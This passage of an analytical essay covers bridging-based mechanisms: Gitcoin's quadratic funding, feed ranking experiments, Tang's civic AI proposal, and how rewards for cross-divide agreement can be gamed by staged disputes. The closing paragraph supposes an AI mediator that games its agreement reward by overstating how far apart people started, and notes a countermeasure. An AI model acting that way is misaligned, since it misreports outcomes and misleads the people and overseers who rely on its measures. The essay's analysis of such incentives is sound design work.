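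Gitcoin, which raises money for open-source software, has run quadratic funding rounds since 2019 and has discounted matching funds for similar donors. Its rounds show that organisers can apply these formulas to real donations. Payouts alone can't show whether a discount removed collusion or penalised a genuine community. Finding out would require independent evidence about the donors and the value of the projects.

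### Bridging in social media feeds

Social media feeds could apply the same idea by ranking posts on how well they bridge divides instead of how many clicks they get. In a 2023 working paper, Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn defined bridging systems as those that increase mutual understanding and trust across divides while leaving room for productive conflict. They treat a feed as a way of allocating attention, much as a facilitator decides who speaks next.

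*Prosocial Media*, a 2025 paper by Weyl, Thorburn, Audrey Tang and others, adds a business model for social media platforms. It distinguishes content that bridges a community's internal divisions from content that balances them by representing each side fairly, much as a consensus statement differs from a slate. A platform would label posts with the communities they bridge or balance, and communities could pay subscriptions to give more weight to the content they value. The paper also proposes subsidies for underserved and emerging communities, which could give an existing community another reason to split in two.

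These are proposals, but researchers have tested whether reranking a feed can affect hostility between parties. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues ran a ten-day field experiment on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. Volunteers who saw fewer of these posts came to feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more came to feel about two points colder.

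The experiment provides causal evidence that ranking matters, at least over ten days. However, it ranked posts by their content rather than by who approved of them, so it supports the goal of bridging-based ranking but does not test a bridging score.

*LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that reorder YouTube's recommendations, using the recorded viewing histories of 97 Americans. When instructed only to personalise the rankings, the models matched people's interests better but showed them a narrower range of political views. Two of the three models also promoted conspiratorial or extremist videos to people who had watched such material before.

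Adding instructions to broaden the range of views and demote such videos greatly reduced this exposure with all three models. The recommendations were less relevant than with pure personalisation but more relevant than YouTube's own ranking. Nobody watched the reordered recommendations, so the study doesn't show how people would have reacted. Showing someone videos from both sides is also different from finding a video that both sides value.

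### Tang and Green's civic AI programme

Tang, now Taiwan's cyber ambassador, wants to apply bridging to AI training. In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (Tang, 2025), she argues that a few companies should not decide what counts as good behaviour for everyone. She proposes assistants adapted to the history, dialect and norms of particular communities. Developers would train them with RLCF, the bridging-based method proposed for AI-written Community Notes.

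Tang's main evidence is Taiwan's response to scam advertisements that used AI-generated images of celebrities. The government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers asking for ideas, and 447 people chosen to mirror the population discussed the problem in groups of ten. Tang writes that parliament unanimously supported new laws within months and that the advertisements were gone by 2025. This is her own account as a former minister, and it doesn't separate the effect of the discussions from that of the laws. The discussions were also between people, so their success doesn't show that a bridging reward would produce a good assistant.

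Tang describes her proposals as tested tools already in use. That is true of Polis and Community Notes, but she cites no trial of an assistant trained this way.

She developed the wider programme with Caroline Green of the University of Oxford. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* sets out the programme's six principles: attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis. They draw on the political theorist Joan Tronto's ethics of care, which treats care as a continuing relationship that includes listening to the people who receive it. Under the competence principle, for example, designers should build tools that promote cooperation and discourage collusion.

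The institute presents the programme as an invitation to collaborate, not a finished framework. A developer would still have to turn the principles into a reward, and the matching fund shows how hard it is to tell cooperation from collusion using behaviour alone. Tang also calls for proof that each participant is a real person, oversight by representative groups of citizens, and public logs. Citizens who know a community could recognise a false split that a formula would miss, though they would need time to investigate.

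### Rewards for staging a dispute

Any system that gives agreement a larger reward when it comes from opponents gives people a reason to become opponents before they agree. Project A's donors could quarrel publicly, back rival projects for a few months and then reunite behind A. A politician or influencer could do the same on a feed that rewards bridging.

Suppose a platform measures the distance between two communities and gives creators one point for each unit they reduce it by. A creator publishes an inflammatory post that increases the distance by ten units, then a conciliatory one that reduces it by ten. The creator earns ten points, although the communities are no closer than before. If the platform also deducted a point for each unit of increase, the two posts together would earn nothing.

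Two colluding accounts could get around that deduction. One would start the dispute, accept the penalty and disappear, while the other collected the reward for ending it. The platform could instead give a reward only when the gap fell below its level before the dispute. That would remove the profit, but it would also deny any reward to someone who helped resolve a real conflict that others had started.

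An AI mediator rewarded for increasing agreement during a conversation could learn the same trick. It could summarise the opening positions as further apart than they were, which would make the increase look larger. Developers could prevent this by recording each person's position before the mediator says anything, as Tessler and colleagues did when they measured division within their groups.
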